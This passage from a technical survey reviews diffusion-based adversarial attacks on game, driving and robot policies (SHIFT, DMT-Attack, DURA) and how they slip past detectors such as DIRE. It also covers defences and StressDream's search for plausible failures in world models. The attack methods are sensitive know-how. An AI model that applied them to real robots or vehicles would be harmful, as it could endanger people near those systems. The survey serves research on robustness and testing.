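The researchers would have to remove faulty samples before selecting by loss, because that selection concentrates them. In ReShoot's data, 4.5 per cent of the edited descriptions did not mention a robot. If the same share of a pool were unusable and all of those samples fell in the tenth with the highest losses, they would make up 45 per cent of that tenth. Selecting by loss would also favour examples in which an edit accidentally moved the cup, making the recorded action wrong.

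## Attacks that use diffusion models to stay realistic

An attacker needs images that mislead a robot's policy without alerting a person or a detector. Three research groups have used diffusion models to make such images. They tested their attacks on trained policies but did not train any policy on the images, so their work covers only the attack side of adversarial training.

### Steering a picture while it forms

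*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes SHIFT, an attack that replaces the image an agent receives. The agents play video games or drive simulated vehicles, and none controls a robot. The attacker knows the true state of the game or road and the agent's policy and defences. After the agent acts on the false image, the simulation continues from the true state.

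In one example, a car approaches a crossing with a pedestrian on it. SHIFT removes the pedestrian from the image, so the agent drives on instead of braking. A pixel attack that can change each pixel by up to 15 of 256 levels makes the image visibly noisy but leaves the pedestrian in place.

The researchers first train a diffusion model on ordinary runs to predict the next frame from the last four frames and actions. During the attack, three influences act on the unfinished image x at each denoising step. One comes from the history h of recent frames and actions:

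noise estimate = Γ · n(x, h) + (1 − Γ) · n(x)

Here n(x, h) is the network's estimate of the noise when it receives the history, n(x) is its estimate without the history, and Γ sets how closely the new frame has to follow from the earlier ones. Another influence pulls the image towards lower return, which is the total reward the agent will collect:

x ← x − g · ∇ₓ Q(s, π(x))

Q(s, a) is the return to be expected after action a in state s. The formula uses the true state s but lets the policy π choose its action from the false image x. Its gradient therefore gives the change to the image that leads the agent to a worse action for the real situation. The number g sets the strength of the pull. The remaining influence keeps the image realistic:

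x ← x − ∇ₓ ‖x − A(x)‖

A is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A was trained only on ordinary frames and reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, so changing x to reduce A's reconstruction error moves x back towards ordinary frames.

The first two influences resemble the KL-penalised attacker described earlier. If the guidance worked perfectly, the program would draw images from

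q(x) ∝ p(x | h) · exp( −g · Q(s, π(x)) )

This is the same exponential formula, with −Q as the loss and 1/g in place of β. A large g therefore has the same effect as a small β. When Sun and colleagues strengthened the guidance, the agent chose wrong actions more often, but the autoencoder's error also rose.

SHIFT has two versions. One uses the true history, so the false image stays close to the real scene, although a pedestrian may vanish between two frames. The other uses a history of the false frames the agent has already seen, so it can build up an imaginary run in which the car has already passed the crossing. Such a run is self-consistent, but a single true frame would show that it is false.

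### Results in games and simulated driving

Sun and colleagues tested five defences. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN train an agent so that small pixel changes have less effect on it. DP-DQN and DMBP use a diffusion model to clean up the observation before the agent acts. The table gives average scores when SHIFT is allowed to attack at every step. Freeway is an Atari game about crossing a busy road, and AirSim is a driving simulator. Without an attack, the undefended agent scored 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in AirSim.

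| Defence | Freeway, true history | Freeway, false history | AirSim, true history | AirSim, false history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

In AirSim, the three agents trained to resist pixel changes did worse under attack than the undefended agent. The defence itself may have caused part of that loss, but the paper does not give these agents' scores without an attack, which would be needed to check. The two cleaning methods worked much better in AirSim when SHIFT used the true history. Both compare the new image with recent frames, so they have no true reference when those frames are also false.

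Older attacks did less damage than SHIFT. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored 29.0 under the pixel attack with a limit of 15 levels, 27.2 under a one-degree rotation of the image, 21.8 under SHIFT with the true history, and 10.6 under SHIFT with the false one. In Highway, a simulated driving task with continuous controls, an agent with DMBP scored 22.5 without an attack, 16.8 under an older attack, and 4.4 and 2.5 under the two versions of SHIFT.

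The paper's claim that SHIFT breaks all known defences and cuts rewards by more than half is too broad. In Freeway, an agent using the DMBP defence lost 35 per cent of the undefended agent's normal score when SHIFT used the true history, and only 9 per cent when SHIFT could attack at most a quarter of the steps. In Doom, a shooting game, the agent still scored 65 of the normal 75 points under the same limit. The false-history version reduced the score to −256 under what looks like the same limit, but it also generates the frames between its attacks to continue the imaginary run, so far more than a quarter of the frames the agent sees may be false.

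The evidence for realism is also mixed. In Freeway, the autoencoder's error was about 1.0 for SHIFT's images and between 3.5 and 15.3 for other attacks' images. But SHIFT directly reduces this error, so the comparison is not an independent test. Two detectors that look for abrupt changes between frames missed SHIFT in the same game, but they also missed the one-degree rotation.

In two games, DIRE, a detector of diffusion-generated images, recognised over 95 per cent of the diffusion model's ordinary outputs but under 5 per cent of SHIFT's images. Sun and colleagues suggest that steering the images towards lower return moves them away from what the model usually produces. If so, SHIFT's images evade DIRE because they are less typical of the diffusion model, which weakens the case that the model keeps them realistic. DIRE was trained only on unattacked outputs, and might do better if it were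 trained on attacked ones.

### Textures and patches against VLAs

In *DMT-Attack*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for a pattern that will disturb a robot when it appears on an ordinary object such as a tablecloth. They search over the initial noise of an unmodified image generator, which keeps most candidates natural-looking, whereas searching over individual pixels tends to produce garish noise. The generator has no information about which textures disturb a robot, so they run the policy in a simulator with each candidate that passes a simple appearance check.

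The researchers measured success over whole rollouts, because a policy may recover from one wrong action. They ran each test twice from the same starting position, once with a plain colour in place of the texture, and calculated

attack success = runs that fail with the texture but succeed with the plain colour / runs that succeed with the plain colour

The tests covered π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT on four groups of LIBERO tasks, with 30 runs of each policy on each group. The starting positions differed from those used to select the textures. UPA-RFAS, the strongest older attack in the comparison, optimises a patch without a diffusion model.

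| Pattern | Average task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain colour | 84.2% | – |
| Random natural texture | 79.2% | 19.7% |
| UPA-RFAS patch | 52.5% | 44.7% |
| DMT-Attack texture | 40.0% | 57.9% |

The attack success rate of 19.7 per cent exaggerates the harm from random textures, because it ignores runs that failed with the plain colour but succeeded with a texture. Task success fell by only five percentage points. The two measures agree better for DMT-Attack, which lowered task success by 44 points. The share of previously successful runs that failed under DMT-Attack ranged from 21 per cent for π0.5 on the Goal tasks to 100 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT on the Object tasks.

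The attack's success depends partly on the tasks used in the search. When Xia and colleagues selected textures on five tasks of each group and tested π0.5 on the other five, attack success was 34.7 per cent, only five percentage points above the best older attack. All the tests were in simulation, with every pattern in the same upper-left region of the image, so they do not show how well the attack would work on a real tablecloth with folds or with objects on it.

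The attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate patch placed in the camera's view. To make the patch, the DURA system adds some noise to an ordinary picture, then removes it in steps while steering the picture to make the robot take an action the attacker has chosen, such as standing still. At each step, DURA also blends in a little of what the picture would have become without the attack, which keeps the content recognisable. It optimises one patch over many frames and instructions so that the patch keeps working as the arm moves.

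| Share of simulated runs that failed | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture as a patch | 39.5% | 20.8% |
| DURA, using only the policy's actions | 86.0% | 100% |
| DURA, using the network's gradients | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary picture alone raised OpenVLA's failure rate by 16 points, so the optimised content accounts for only part of the increase over the runs without a patch. Han and colleagues also tested whether the attacker controlled the arm by measuring how often OpenVLA carried out the chosen action. It did so in 25 per cent of steps without a patch, 67 per cent when DURA used only the policy's actions, and 82 per cent when DURA used the gradients.

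The paper reports a failure rate of 79.3 per cent for "physical" patches, but this figure also comes from simulation. The researchers designed those patches using a version of OpenVLA trained on recordings of real robots, then tested them on LIBERO.

Only DURA was tried on a physical robot. A Franka arm had to put a slice of bread in a basket. When the researchers placed a printed patch in the camera's view, the arm stopped. It continued when they removed the patch and stopped again when they put it back. In other runs, the patch made the arm move forward by mistake. These runs show that the attack can still work when the patch is printed and seen through a real camera. The paper illustrates them but gives no success rate, so it does not establish how reliable the attack is outside simulation.

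On six automatic measures of appearance, Han and colleagues found that DURA's patches were closer to the original scene than those of three older attacks. Xia and colleagues used a detector that compares image features with those of ordinary scenes. It flagged 45 per cent of scenes with a DMT-Attack texture and at least 97.5 per cent of those with older patches. Its threshold was set to flag about 5 per cent of ordinary scenes, so scenes with DMT-Attack textures were still flagged far more often than ordinary ones. Xia and colleagues did not test scenes with random natural textures, so it is unclear whether the detector reacts to the attack or to any new pattern.

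### Looking natural and happening by chance

An image can look natural and still show something that almost never happens. Sun and colleagues count a false frame as consistent with the history if the event it shows has any probability above zero, so even an event that occurs once in a billion runs qualifies. Meeting this condition is enough for an attacker, who only needs the agent to accept the image.

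An engineer who wants a reliable robot also has to weigh each scene by how often it occurs. In the DMT-Attack results, random textures caused a five-point loss, while textures found by searching for harmful patterns caused a 44-point loss. A workshop that buys a new tablecloth for its sorting arm faces something like the smaller loss. It would face the larger one only if somebody had searched for a harmful pattern and put it on the table.

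Conversely, some common events produce unnatural-looking images, such as a drop of water on the lens, glare from a window or a half-transmitted frame. The autoencoder in SHIFT would steer the attack away from such images if its training frames contained none. An attacker of this kind could therefore produce a training set full of deceptive images that rarely occur, but without the faults that real cameras develop.

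Training on deceptions as if they were common can also make an agent worse. Suppose a car's camera shows an empty crossing, but there is a probability p that a pedestrian is hidden from view. If a collision costs 1,000 and an unnecessary stop costs 1, the car should brake when

1,000 · p > 1 · (1 − p)

which means when p exceeds about 0.1 per cent. If ordinary camera faults hide a pedestrian at one in 100,000 crossings that look empty, the car should drive on. Now suppose an engineer adds SHIFT's images to the training data until half of the empty-looking crossings conceal a pedestrian. The best policy for that data stops at every empty crossing. This could be right for a car under constant attack, but it would make an ordinary car useless.

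A harmful tablecloth does not create this conflict, because the arm should grasp the cup the same way whatever the pattern. How rare the pattern is affects only how much training effort it deserves.

### Defences against pixel noise

Defences built for small pixel changes did not reliably protect agents against SHIFT or DURA, and Xia and colleagues did not test any against DMT-Attack. Training an agent to act the same way on all images within a pixel limit does not help when the attacker's images fall outside that limit. Cleaning methods replace an odd image with a more likely one, so they have little to correct in a convincing false image that already looks likely.

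Compression and added noise work as defences only if the attack depends on fine detail. Han and colleagues tested three such defences: JPEG compression, fewer brightness levels and random noise. Under the strongest compression, DURA still caused 90 per cent of OpenVLA's runs and all of π0-FAST's runs to fail. Against the other two defences, it succeeded in 98 to 100 per cent of runs. Such defences can also be weak against patches that do not look natural. *Detect and Suppress* (2026), which proposes a defence that intervenes inside the VLA, notes that compression and blur gave limited protection against earlier patch attacks.

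*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that avoids the problem by not judging appearance. It uses a set of masks that each hide part of the image, with enough masks that at least one fully covers any patch up to a certain size, wherever it lies. For each mask, the program computes the policy's action on the masked image, then recomputes it with each mask in the set added as a second mask. It accepts the first action only if no second mask changes it by more than a calibrated tolerance. One of the second masks must have hidden the patch, so the accepted action is close to one that the patch could not have influenced.

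This guarantee applies to any patch content, including a picture made with a diffusion model. It does not apply to a tablecloth larger than the certified size, or to SHIFT, which replaces the whole frame. It ensures success at the task only if the policy can do the task with parts of its view hidden. The checks also require a lot of computation, since a single decision with 30 masks could take more than 900 runs of the policy network.

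*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defends a policy by using its attention, a measure of how strongly it responds to each part of the image. The program looks for regions that keep attracting attention although the arm and gripper are elsewhere, then tries local edits to those regions. Under one patch attack, this raised OpenVLA's success rate from 0 to 52.9 per cent. Success ranged from 38.3 to 54.6 per cent across four attacks, none of which used a diffusion model. The method might work against DMT-Attack, whose search partly rewards textures that shift the policy's attention, but local edits suit a small patch better than a pattern that covers the table.

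### What retraining would require

The adversarial fine-tuning of VLAs described earlier protected policies well against the patches used in training but less well against new ones. Training on diffusion-made attacks would probably have the same problem, so engineers would have to repeat the search for attacks as the policy changes.

That search takes time. SHIFT needs about 0.2 seconds for each small grey image, ten times as long as the pixel attacks in the comparison. Generating a million images one at a time would take 56 hours instead of less than six. DURA can reuse one patch in many frames, but a policy trained on a single patch may learn only to ignore that patch. If the attacker has no access to the network's gradients, each new patch can require about 200,000 queries to the policy.

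For textures and patches, the recorded actions stay correct as long as the pattern does not hide anything the robot needs to see. A comparison policy should train on as many ordinary pictures and random textures as the adversarially trained policy sees attack patterns. An ordinary picture did considerable harm in DURA's tests, so this simpler training might remove part of the weakness without searching for attacks.

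SHIFT is harder to defend against, because the false image may lack the information needed to choose the correct action. For example, a cleaning model cannot recover a pedestrian from an image of an empty crossing. It can learn to undo simpler changes, such as rotation. After Sun and colleagues fine-tuned DMBP's cleaning model on randomly rotated and shifted images, the agent scored about 20 of 21 points in Pong under a three-degree rotation.

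A policy with a memory could learn to brake when a pedestrian vanishes between two frames, which would help against the version of SHIFT that uses the true history. Engineers would need to train it on sequences that include the true frames before the attack, and on real cases of pedestrians walking out of view, so that it does not treat every disappearance as an attack. If all the earlier frames are false too, more training on the same camera cannot reveal the pedestrian. The car would need another source of information that the attacker does not control, such as a laser scanner.

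## Steering a video model towards plausible failures: StressDream

The same robot arm movement can succeed one time and fail the next. If the arm drops an open bag of coffee beans into a box from high up, the beans may stay in the bag or spill. A video world model trained on many such runs can generate both outcomes, but each video shows only one, usually the more common one. *StressDream*, by Junwon Seo and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, NVIDIA and two other universities, describes a way to search for the bad outcome. The attacker changes only the initial noise and keeps the world model's weights, the starting images and the robot's planned actions fixed.

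The usual alternative is to generate videos at random. Yang's *WorldGym* evaluates VLAs this way, with a vision-language model as the judge, and reports that success rates in the world model correlate highly with real ones. Random sampling estimates how often a policy fails, but it finds rare failures slowly. If an action spills the beans in 2 per cent of videos, ten random videos will contain no spill 82 per cent of the time.

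### The worst outcome of a planned action

StressDream's objective has two levels:

minimise over a in A [ max over ε of C( f(ε, h, a) ) ]

Here f is the world model, h the recent observations, a a planned sequence of actions and ε the initial noise. C is high when the video shows a bad outcome. The attacker searches for the noise that maximizes C, and the engineer then prefers the action sequence in the set A whose worst video has the lowest C.

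Suppose the sorting arm can either drop a tin into the tray from 10 cm or set it down gently. Random videos may show both movements succeeding. If the attacker finds a video in which the tin bounces out after being dropped, but none in which it bounces out after being set down, the engineer should choose the gentle movement.

Most of the attacks described so far alter a policy's observations so that it chooses a worse action. StressDream fixes the actions before the video begins and changes how the surroundings respond to them. The policy does not run during the video, so it cannot react to those changes. If a tin slips from the gripper, the arm continues its planned motion, although the policy might pick the tin up again on a real robot. StressDream's assessment of a plan can therefore underestimate how well the policy would perform.

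### A yes-or-no question as the score

To measure how bad a video is, the program shows it to a vision-language model and asks a question such as whether coffee beans have spilled on the table. The model has to answer with one word, and the score compares the probabilities of the two answers:

C_sem = log p(yes | video, question) − log p(no | video, question)

Gradient ascent can use the probabilities because they change gradually, whereas the answer itself stays at "no" until it switches to "yes". If the probability of "yes" rises from 2 to 4 per cent, the score rises from −3.9 to −3.2, which shows that the attack is moving in the right direction long before a spill is visible. When the question asks about success, for example whether two blocks are stacked, the attacker tries to raise the probability of "no" instead.

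For the robot arm, Seo and colleagues used Qwen3-VL, an openly available model, because the search needs gradients that commercial models do not provide. They gave it all three camera views at once because it detected failures much less well from a single view. Ordinary Qwen models were less reliable at judging how vehicles and pedestrians move relative to each other, so for driving the researchers used a version fine-tuned on driving videos, together with X-CLIP, a network that measures how well a video matches a sentence. X-CLIP's score is the video's similarity to a description of the event minus its similarity to a description of the event not happening.

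### A shortcut past the denoising steps

The attacker needs to know how each number in the initial noise affects the score. Between the two lie 50 denoising steps, each of which runs a large network. By the chain rule, the exact gradient is

∇_ε C = J₅₀ᵀ · J₄₉ᵀ · … · J₁ᵀ · ∇ₒ C

where o is the finished latent code of the video and Jₜ describes how the output of denoising step t changes with its input. Computing this product means storing the intermediate results of all 50 steps. For the driving model, it was impractical even on a graphics card with 80 gigabytes of memory.

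The shortcut relies on the form of a denoising step:

xₜ₋₁ = aₜ · xₜ + bₜ · n(xₜ)

The numbers aₜ and bₜ are fixed in advance, and n is the network's estimate of the noise. Earlier work by Ahn and colleagues on image generators found that each number in n(xₜ) depends mainly on the matching number in xₜ, and by a similar amount everywhere. If that amount is ρₜ, then Jₜ is just the number aₜ + bₜρₜ multiplied by the identity matrix. The whole product collapses into a single number β:

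∇_ε C ≈ β · ∇ₒ C

So if raising one number in the finished code would make the spill more convincing, the program raises the number at the same position in the initial noise. It only has to differentiate through the vision-language model.

The score rose steadily when the researchers used the shortcut on the driving model. On the robot-arm model, where they could also compute the full gradient, the shortcut raised the score but, surprisingly, the full gradient did not. They suspect that the full gradient shrinks or loses precision over 50 steps. The shortcut is therefore useful in practice, but its accuracy is unknown because the researchers had no reliable gradient to compare it with.

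### Where random noise lies

An attacker that optimises only the score soon produces noise unlike anything the generator received in training, and the video becomes incoherent. *What Is It Like to Be a Noise* (2026) describes the same drift in image generators, where optimising the initial noise is a common technique, and proposes an entropy-based penalty. Keeping the noise where its probability density is high would be the wrong remedy when the noise has many dimensions.

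The robot-arm model generates five frames for each of three cameras. Each compressed frame has 4 channels of 24 by 40 numbers, so the initial noise contains

D = 5 · 3 · 4 · 24 · 40 = 57,600

independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The density is proportional to exp(−r²/2), where r is the length of the noise vector, so it is highest at the zero vector. But there is hardly any space near zero. The amount of space at distance r grows as r^(D−1), and the probability of drawing a vector of length r is therefore proportional to

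r^(D−1) · exp(−r²/2)

To find the peak, we take the logarithm and set its derivative to zero:

(D − 1)/r − r = 0, so r = √(D − 1) ≈ 240

The second derivative at the peak is −2, so the standard deviation is about 1/√2, or 0.7. About 95 per cent of random draws have a length between 238.6 and 241.4. The density at zero is e^28,800 times the density at a length of 240, but a random draw will practically never land close to zero, because all 57,600 numbers would have to be tiny at once.

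Nearly all draws from the noise distribution fall in a region called the typical set, and a diffusion model learns to denoise only vectors from this region. Seo and colleagues show examples where people become blurry or turn into vehicles in videos generated from noise that has high probability density but lies outside the typical set.

### Three penalties on unusual noise

The first penalty keeps the length of the noise vector close to the usual value:

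C_norm = −( ‖ε‖ − √D )²

Length alone is not enough. If every one of the 57,600 numbers equals 1, the vector has a length of exactly 240 but looks like a flat grey picture. A second penalty, for departures from isotropy, tests whether the numbers vary independently. The program shuffles them, cuts them into m groups of k numbers, and calculates

C_iso = −(1/k) · ‖ S − I ‖², where S = (1/m) Σ εᵢ εᵢᵀ

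Here εᵢ is one group, I is the identity matrix, and the norm adds up the squares of all the entries. The matrix S records the average size of the value at each position in a group and how strongly that value varies with the values at every other position. The robot-arm experiments used k = 240, which gives 240 groups. By this formula, ordinary noise has an average penalty of about 1, and the array of ones has a penalty of 239.

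Shuffling makes this test blind to spatial arrangement. Suppose someone takes ordinary noise and sorts it so that the large numbers are on the left of the frame and the small ones on the right. The length and the shuffled groups give nothing away, but the array now has a smooth slope across it. The third penalty uses a Fourier transform, which breaks the array down into waves from broad to fine, and compares the average power p_b in each of B frequency bands:

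C_spec = −(1/B) Σ ( p_b − p̄ )²

Random noise has about the same power in every band, so a slope or a regular ripple increases the penalty. The full search then works as follows:

1. The program draws random noise and generates a video of the planned actions.
2. It scores the video and computes the gradient of the score with respect to the video's latent code.
3. It multiplies this gradient by β and adds the weighted gradients of the three penalties. If the result is longer than 1, the program shortens it to 1.
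4. It moves the noise by this amount. If the length of the noise now differs from √D by more than 3, the program rescales the noise to √D.
5. After 10 or 20 rounds, it returns the video with the highest score from the vision-language model.

As in Agarwal and Chinchali's attack, the penalties guide the search but are not used in the final choice. The rescaling in step 4 limits how much the search can distort the length of the noise, but there is no such hard limit for the other two properties.

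Step 3 also makes the search very local. Ten steps of length 1 or less can move the noise by only about 10, whereas two independent random draws are about √(2D), or 339, apart. The paper describes the search as a refinement of the first draw and suggests starting from the best of several draws. If StressDream finds no failure, the model may still generate one from a different starting point.

### A car with known dynamics

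Seo and colleagues tested the method in three settings.

| | Simulated car | Driving | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 1 frame | 25 frames (2.5 s) | 5 frames from 3 cameras (1 s) |
| Numbers in the noise | 1,024 | 921,600 | 57,600 |
| Usual length of the noise | 32 | 960 | 240 |
| Denoising steps | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Search steps | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Gradient | exact | shortcut | shortcut |

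The simulated car moves at a constant speed and has a steering fault that gives it a 20 per cent chance, at each moment, of turning in the opposite direction to its command. The danger zone is a circle with a radius of 25 cm in the middle of the area. The researchers trained a small world model on 4,000 random drives, then prepared 5,000 new starting positions with steering commands. They simulated each one 10,000 times with the true equations and labelled it dangerous if at least one run entered the circle.

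A car that starts far from the circle and drives past it cannot enter it, whatever the steering fault does, so any video that shows it entering must be wrong. The attacker used a network that predicted the car's distance from danger instead of a vision-language model.

StressDream found most of the dangerous cases and raised few false alarms. Sampling one random video, or taking the worst of ten, often missed the danger. The attacker without its three penalties produced many failures that could not happen, as did classifier guidance, which pushes the image towards failure during denoising. When the researchers searched for the safest outcome instead, StressDream again stayed close to what the true equations allowed, while the other two methods produced videos that were safer than possible.

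They then removed the penalties one at a time. The first column of numbers comes from a separate network that estimates how much the generated images differ from the training images, with higher values meaning a larger difference.

| Method | Distance from training images | Log-probability of the length | Isotropy penalty | Spectral penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random video | 167.1 | −7.6 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
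| StressDream | 171.7 | −6.3 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Without the spectral penalty | 172.2 | −6.3 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Without the isotropy penalty | 187.3 | −5.6 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Without the length penalty | 206.1 | −31.7 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Without any penalty | 696.6 | −717.6 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Classifier guidance | 194.5 | −7.6 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The length penalty mattered most, and the isotropy penalty helped too. Removing the spectral penalty barely changed the images, so StressDream overstates the case for combining all three, at least for a model this small. StressDream's noise also had a flatter spectrum than real random noise. The penalties pull the noise's statistics towards their expected values instead of allowing the usual variation around them, though this did not visibly harm the images here.

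The car study is the best evidence that the penalties keep the generated failures plausible, but it used the exact gradient, five denoising steps and a purpose-built danger score. The larger experiments depend on the shortcut and the vision-language model, which the car study does not test.

### Events in traffic

For driving, the researchers used Vista, a world model that predicts the view from a car's front camera, given the path the car will take. They fine-tuned it on recordings that included collisions. The test set had 100 clips of events in eight categories, such as a pedestrian crossing or a vehicle merging into the lane, and 200 clips of imminent collisions. Each video started about two and a half seconds before the event, and the attacker had to make the event appear in it.

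Because the attacker had optimised against its own scoring models, the researchers used other models to judge the videos. WorldModelBench rated how well each video followed its description and whether it respected physics and common sense. Google's Gemini also rated how well the video matched the description. StressDream's videos matched the named events better than the best of an equal number of random videos. On five examples of rare events, 20 search steps also did better than 40 random videos, though five examples are too few to show how large the advantage is in general.

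Without the penalties, the videos looked worse and matched the events less well. Realism helped the attacker here because a judge cannot recognise a collision when the objects are too blurred to identify. Even with the penalties, quality declined slightly in the later steps, so a longer search is not always better.

The named event had happened in every clip, so the test fairly measures whether the attacker can find a possible event. It cannot measure false alarms, because it included no clips in which the event was impossible. An attacker that put a collision into every video would have done well at matching the descriptions.

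### Failures of a robot arm

*Ctrl-World*, the world model for the robot arm, predicts all its camera views together, including the wrist view, and follows the arm's commands frame by frame. Seo and colleagues chose six tasks in which small differences in contact can decide the outcome:

- stacking one wooden block on another
- putting a knife into a light plastic bowl that tips over easily
- pulling a knife out from under a spoon without knocking the spoon off its plate
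- pouring coffee beans from a cup into a bowl
- moving an open bag of coffee beans into a box
- moving an open bag of gummy bears into a box

StressDream fine-tuned the world model on 100 to 250 recordings of each task, including both successes and failures. The test used 100 additional failed runs. The world model was given the first images and recorded actions from each run, and people judged whether the resulting video also showed a failure.

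Recall, the share of real failures that the videos reproduced, rose from 54 per cent without steering to 94 per cent with StressDream. Unsteered videos often showed the arm succeeding with actions that had failed in reality. People judged the videos, so the attacker could not have raised recall merely by fooling the vision-language model.

A method that always predicts failure has a recall of 100 per cent, so the recall figure means little unless false alarms are also considered. StressDream generated failures for some runs that had succeeded. The researchers argue that these are not necessarily mistakes, because a risky movement can succeed by luck. If the arm swung the coffee bag wildly and no beans fell out, a video of spilled beans is a reasonable warning. They report that many of the flagged runs did look risky, and StressDream did not flag every successful run.

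This explanation is plausible but untested. The researchers could have tested it by replaying the successful runs on the real arm, perhaps 20 times each. If the flagged movements failed more often than the others, the alarms would be justified. Judging afterwards that a movement looks risky is much weaker evidence, especially for someone who has just seen a video of it failing.

### Can the attacker invent a failure?

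Seo and colleagues claim that StressDream produces an event only if the world model's learned distribution supports it. Apart from the simulated car, their main test compared a version of Vista trained on collisions with one that was not. When they steered both towards a collision, the version without collision training failed to produce convincing ones. Its steered videos matched the description of a collision less well than random videos from the version trained on collisions.

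The test supports the claim for the named event. But in the paper's example, the second version made the other vehicle disappear just before the impact, so the video was still impossible even though it contained no invented collision. An engineer who checked only for a collision would find none and might conclude that the manoeuvre was safe.

Examples from the robot arm support the same conclusion. StressDream made beans spill from an open coffee bag but not from a closed one, and it did not make sticky gummy bears spill from an open bag. The closed bag is the better example because spilled gummy bears are the failure that defines one of the paper's six tasks, and the paper describes that risk as lower than with coffee beans but not absent.

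The attacker's failure to find a collision is weak evidence that the model gives collisions no probability, because a search that moves only a short distance from its starting noise can miss an event that the model would produce from other noise. Comparing the two versions of Vista helps, since the same kind of search succeeded in one of them, but only the simulated car has a known answer for each case.

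The paper acknowledges that StressDream inherits the world model's errors and gaps, and recommends training world models on failures as well as successes.

### Possible failures and likely ones

The penalties also don't measure how often a failure will happen. Noise that leads to a spill passes all three tests equally well whether spills occur in half of all videos or one in a million. The frequency depends on how much of the typical set leads to a spill, and a single noise vector gives no information about that.

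The simulated car's steering fault, for example, has a 20 per cent probability of causing a wrong turn at any one moment, so noise that produces one is quite ordinary. Ten wrong turns in a row have a probability of about one in ten million, but the noise at each of the ten moments can still look ordinary. In principle, the attacker could therefore create a disaster from a long chain of coincidences. It cannot have done so often in the car study, because such cases would have counted as false alarms.

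*Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) found the same problem in self-driving cars. Its attacks were mistakes in detecting other vehicles, each given a high likelihood by a statistical model of the detector. The resulting failures seemed likely to occur, yet none had appeared while the researchers tuned the planner. The paper explains that the probability of failure depends on the likelihood added up over all the detector outputs that cause a failure, and this total can be tiny even if each output has a high likelihood.

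Another approach includes probability in the search itself. Adaptive stress testing, as *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) formulates it, looks for the most likely run that ends in a failure:

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ being a failure

Here the aₜ are the simulator's disturbances and the sₜ are the states that follow. This requires the probability of each simulator step, which is difficult to obtain for a video. StressDream instead searches for the worst outcome within the typical set.

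A min-max objective may not distinguish an action that often fails from one that rarely does. Suppose dropping a tin fails in 30 per cent of cases and setting it down fails in one of 100,000. If the attacker finds a failure for both, their worst cases look equally bad, and the objective gives no reason to prefer setting it down. StressDream's short search may make very rare failures harder to find, but this is not guaranteed. An engineer could use StressDream to find which actions can fail, then generate a few hundred random videos of those actions to estimate how often they do.

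### How the policy improved

In the final experiment, Seo and colleagues used the attacker to improve π0.5. They fine-tuned the policy, using the attacker to set how much each demonstration counted, rather than having the robot compare several actions and pick the safest while it was working.

For each task they had 40 demonstrations, all of them successful. They ran the attacker on the recorded actions of each one and gave it a weight:

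w = 1.0 if the task still succeeded in the steered video

w = 0.1 if it failed

The policy then learned to imitate the demonstrations in the usual way, except that each demonstration's loss was multiplied by its weight. The weights also determined how often the training program drew each demonstration. If the two effects multiply, a risky demonstration had about a hundredth of the influence of a safe one.

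The comparison policy trained on the same 40 demonstrations, weighted equally. It succeeded in 39 per cent of rollouts, while the policy trained with the attacker's weights succeeded in 71 per cent and did better on every task. With 20 rollouts for each of six tasks, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

As with RoboART, the generator only influenced which real recordings the policy learned from. This is a small part of adversarial training, because the policy never practises handling the failures that the attacker finds. The researchers also did not repeat the process by attacking the retrained policy.

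The method needs some demonstrations to be safer than others. If a person has always dropped the tins from too high, the attacker will flag every recording. All of them then receive the same weight of 0.1, so their relative influence does not change and the policy still learns to drop tins.

The experiment shows that the weights were useful, but not how much of the gain required steering the model by searching through the initial noise. Two comparisons are missing. A third policy could have trained with weights from random videos of the same demonstrations, since those videos would already have revealed some of the risky demonstrations. People could also have picked out the careful demonstrations by eye, which would take less than an hour for 40 short recordings.

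### Computing time and the choice of question

Generating one driving video takes one to two minutes on an H100, a data-centre graphics card, and a search with 20 steps takes about half an hour. Running 10,000 searches would therefore take 5,000 hours on one card. Most of this time is spent generating the videos, so choosing the best of 20 random videos takes only slightly less time. World models that need fewer denoising steps would speed up both methods, and might also make the exact gradient practical.

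StressDream can also miss failures that develop over longer tasks. The robot-arm model generates about one second of video at a time, starting each segment from the end of the last, and StressDream optimises the noise for each segment in turn without considering later ones. Suppose a knife will miss the bowl in the fourth second only if it shifts slightly in the gripper during the first. The first segment contains no failure for the vision-language model to recognise, so the optimisation is unlikely to make the knife shift. A search over all the segments together could find such failures, but the researchers have not built one.

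Finally, somebody has to name the failure in advance. A search for spilled beans does not target videos in which the arm knocks over a cup, unless the cup spills beans too. The wording of the question also matters, and the vision-language model sometimes gives a higher score without any meaningful change in the video. By the paper's definition, the arm fails the stacked-cutlery task if the spoon falls off the plate or if the arm does not pick up the knife. The question covers only whether the spoon is on the plate, so the attacker does not target videos in which the arm misses the knife.

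## Training on generated worst-case trajectories: AD-RRL

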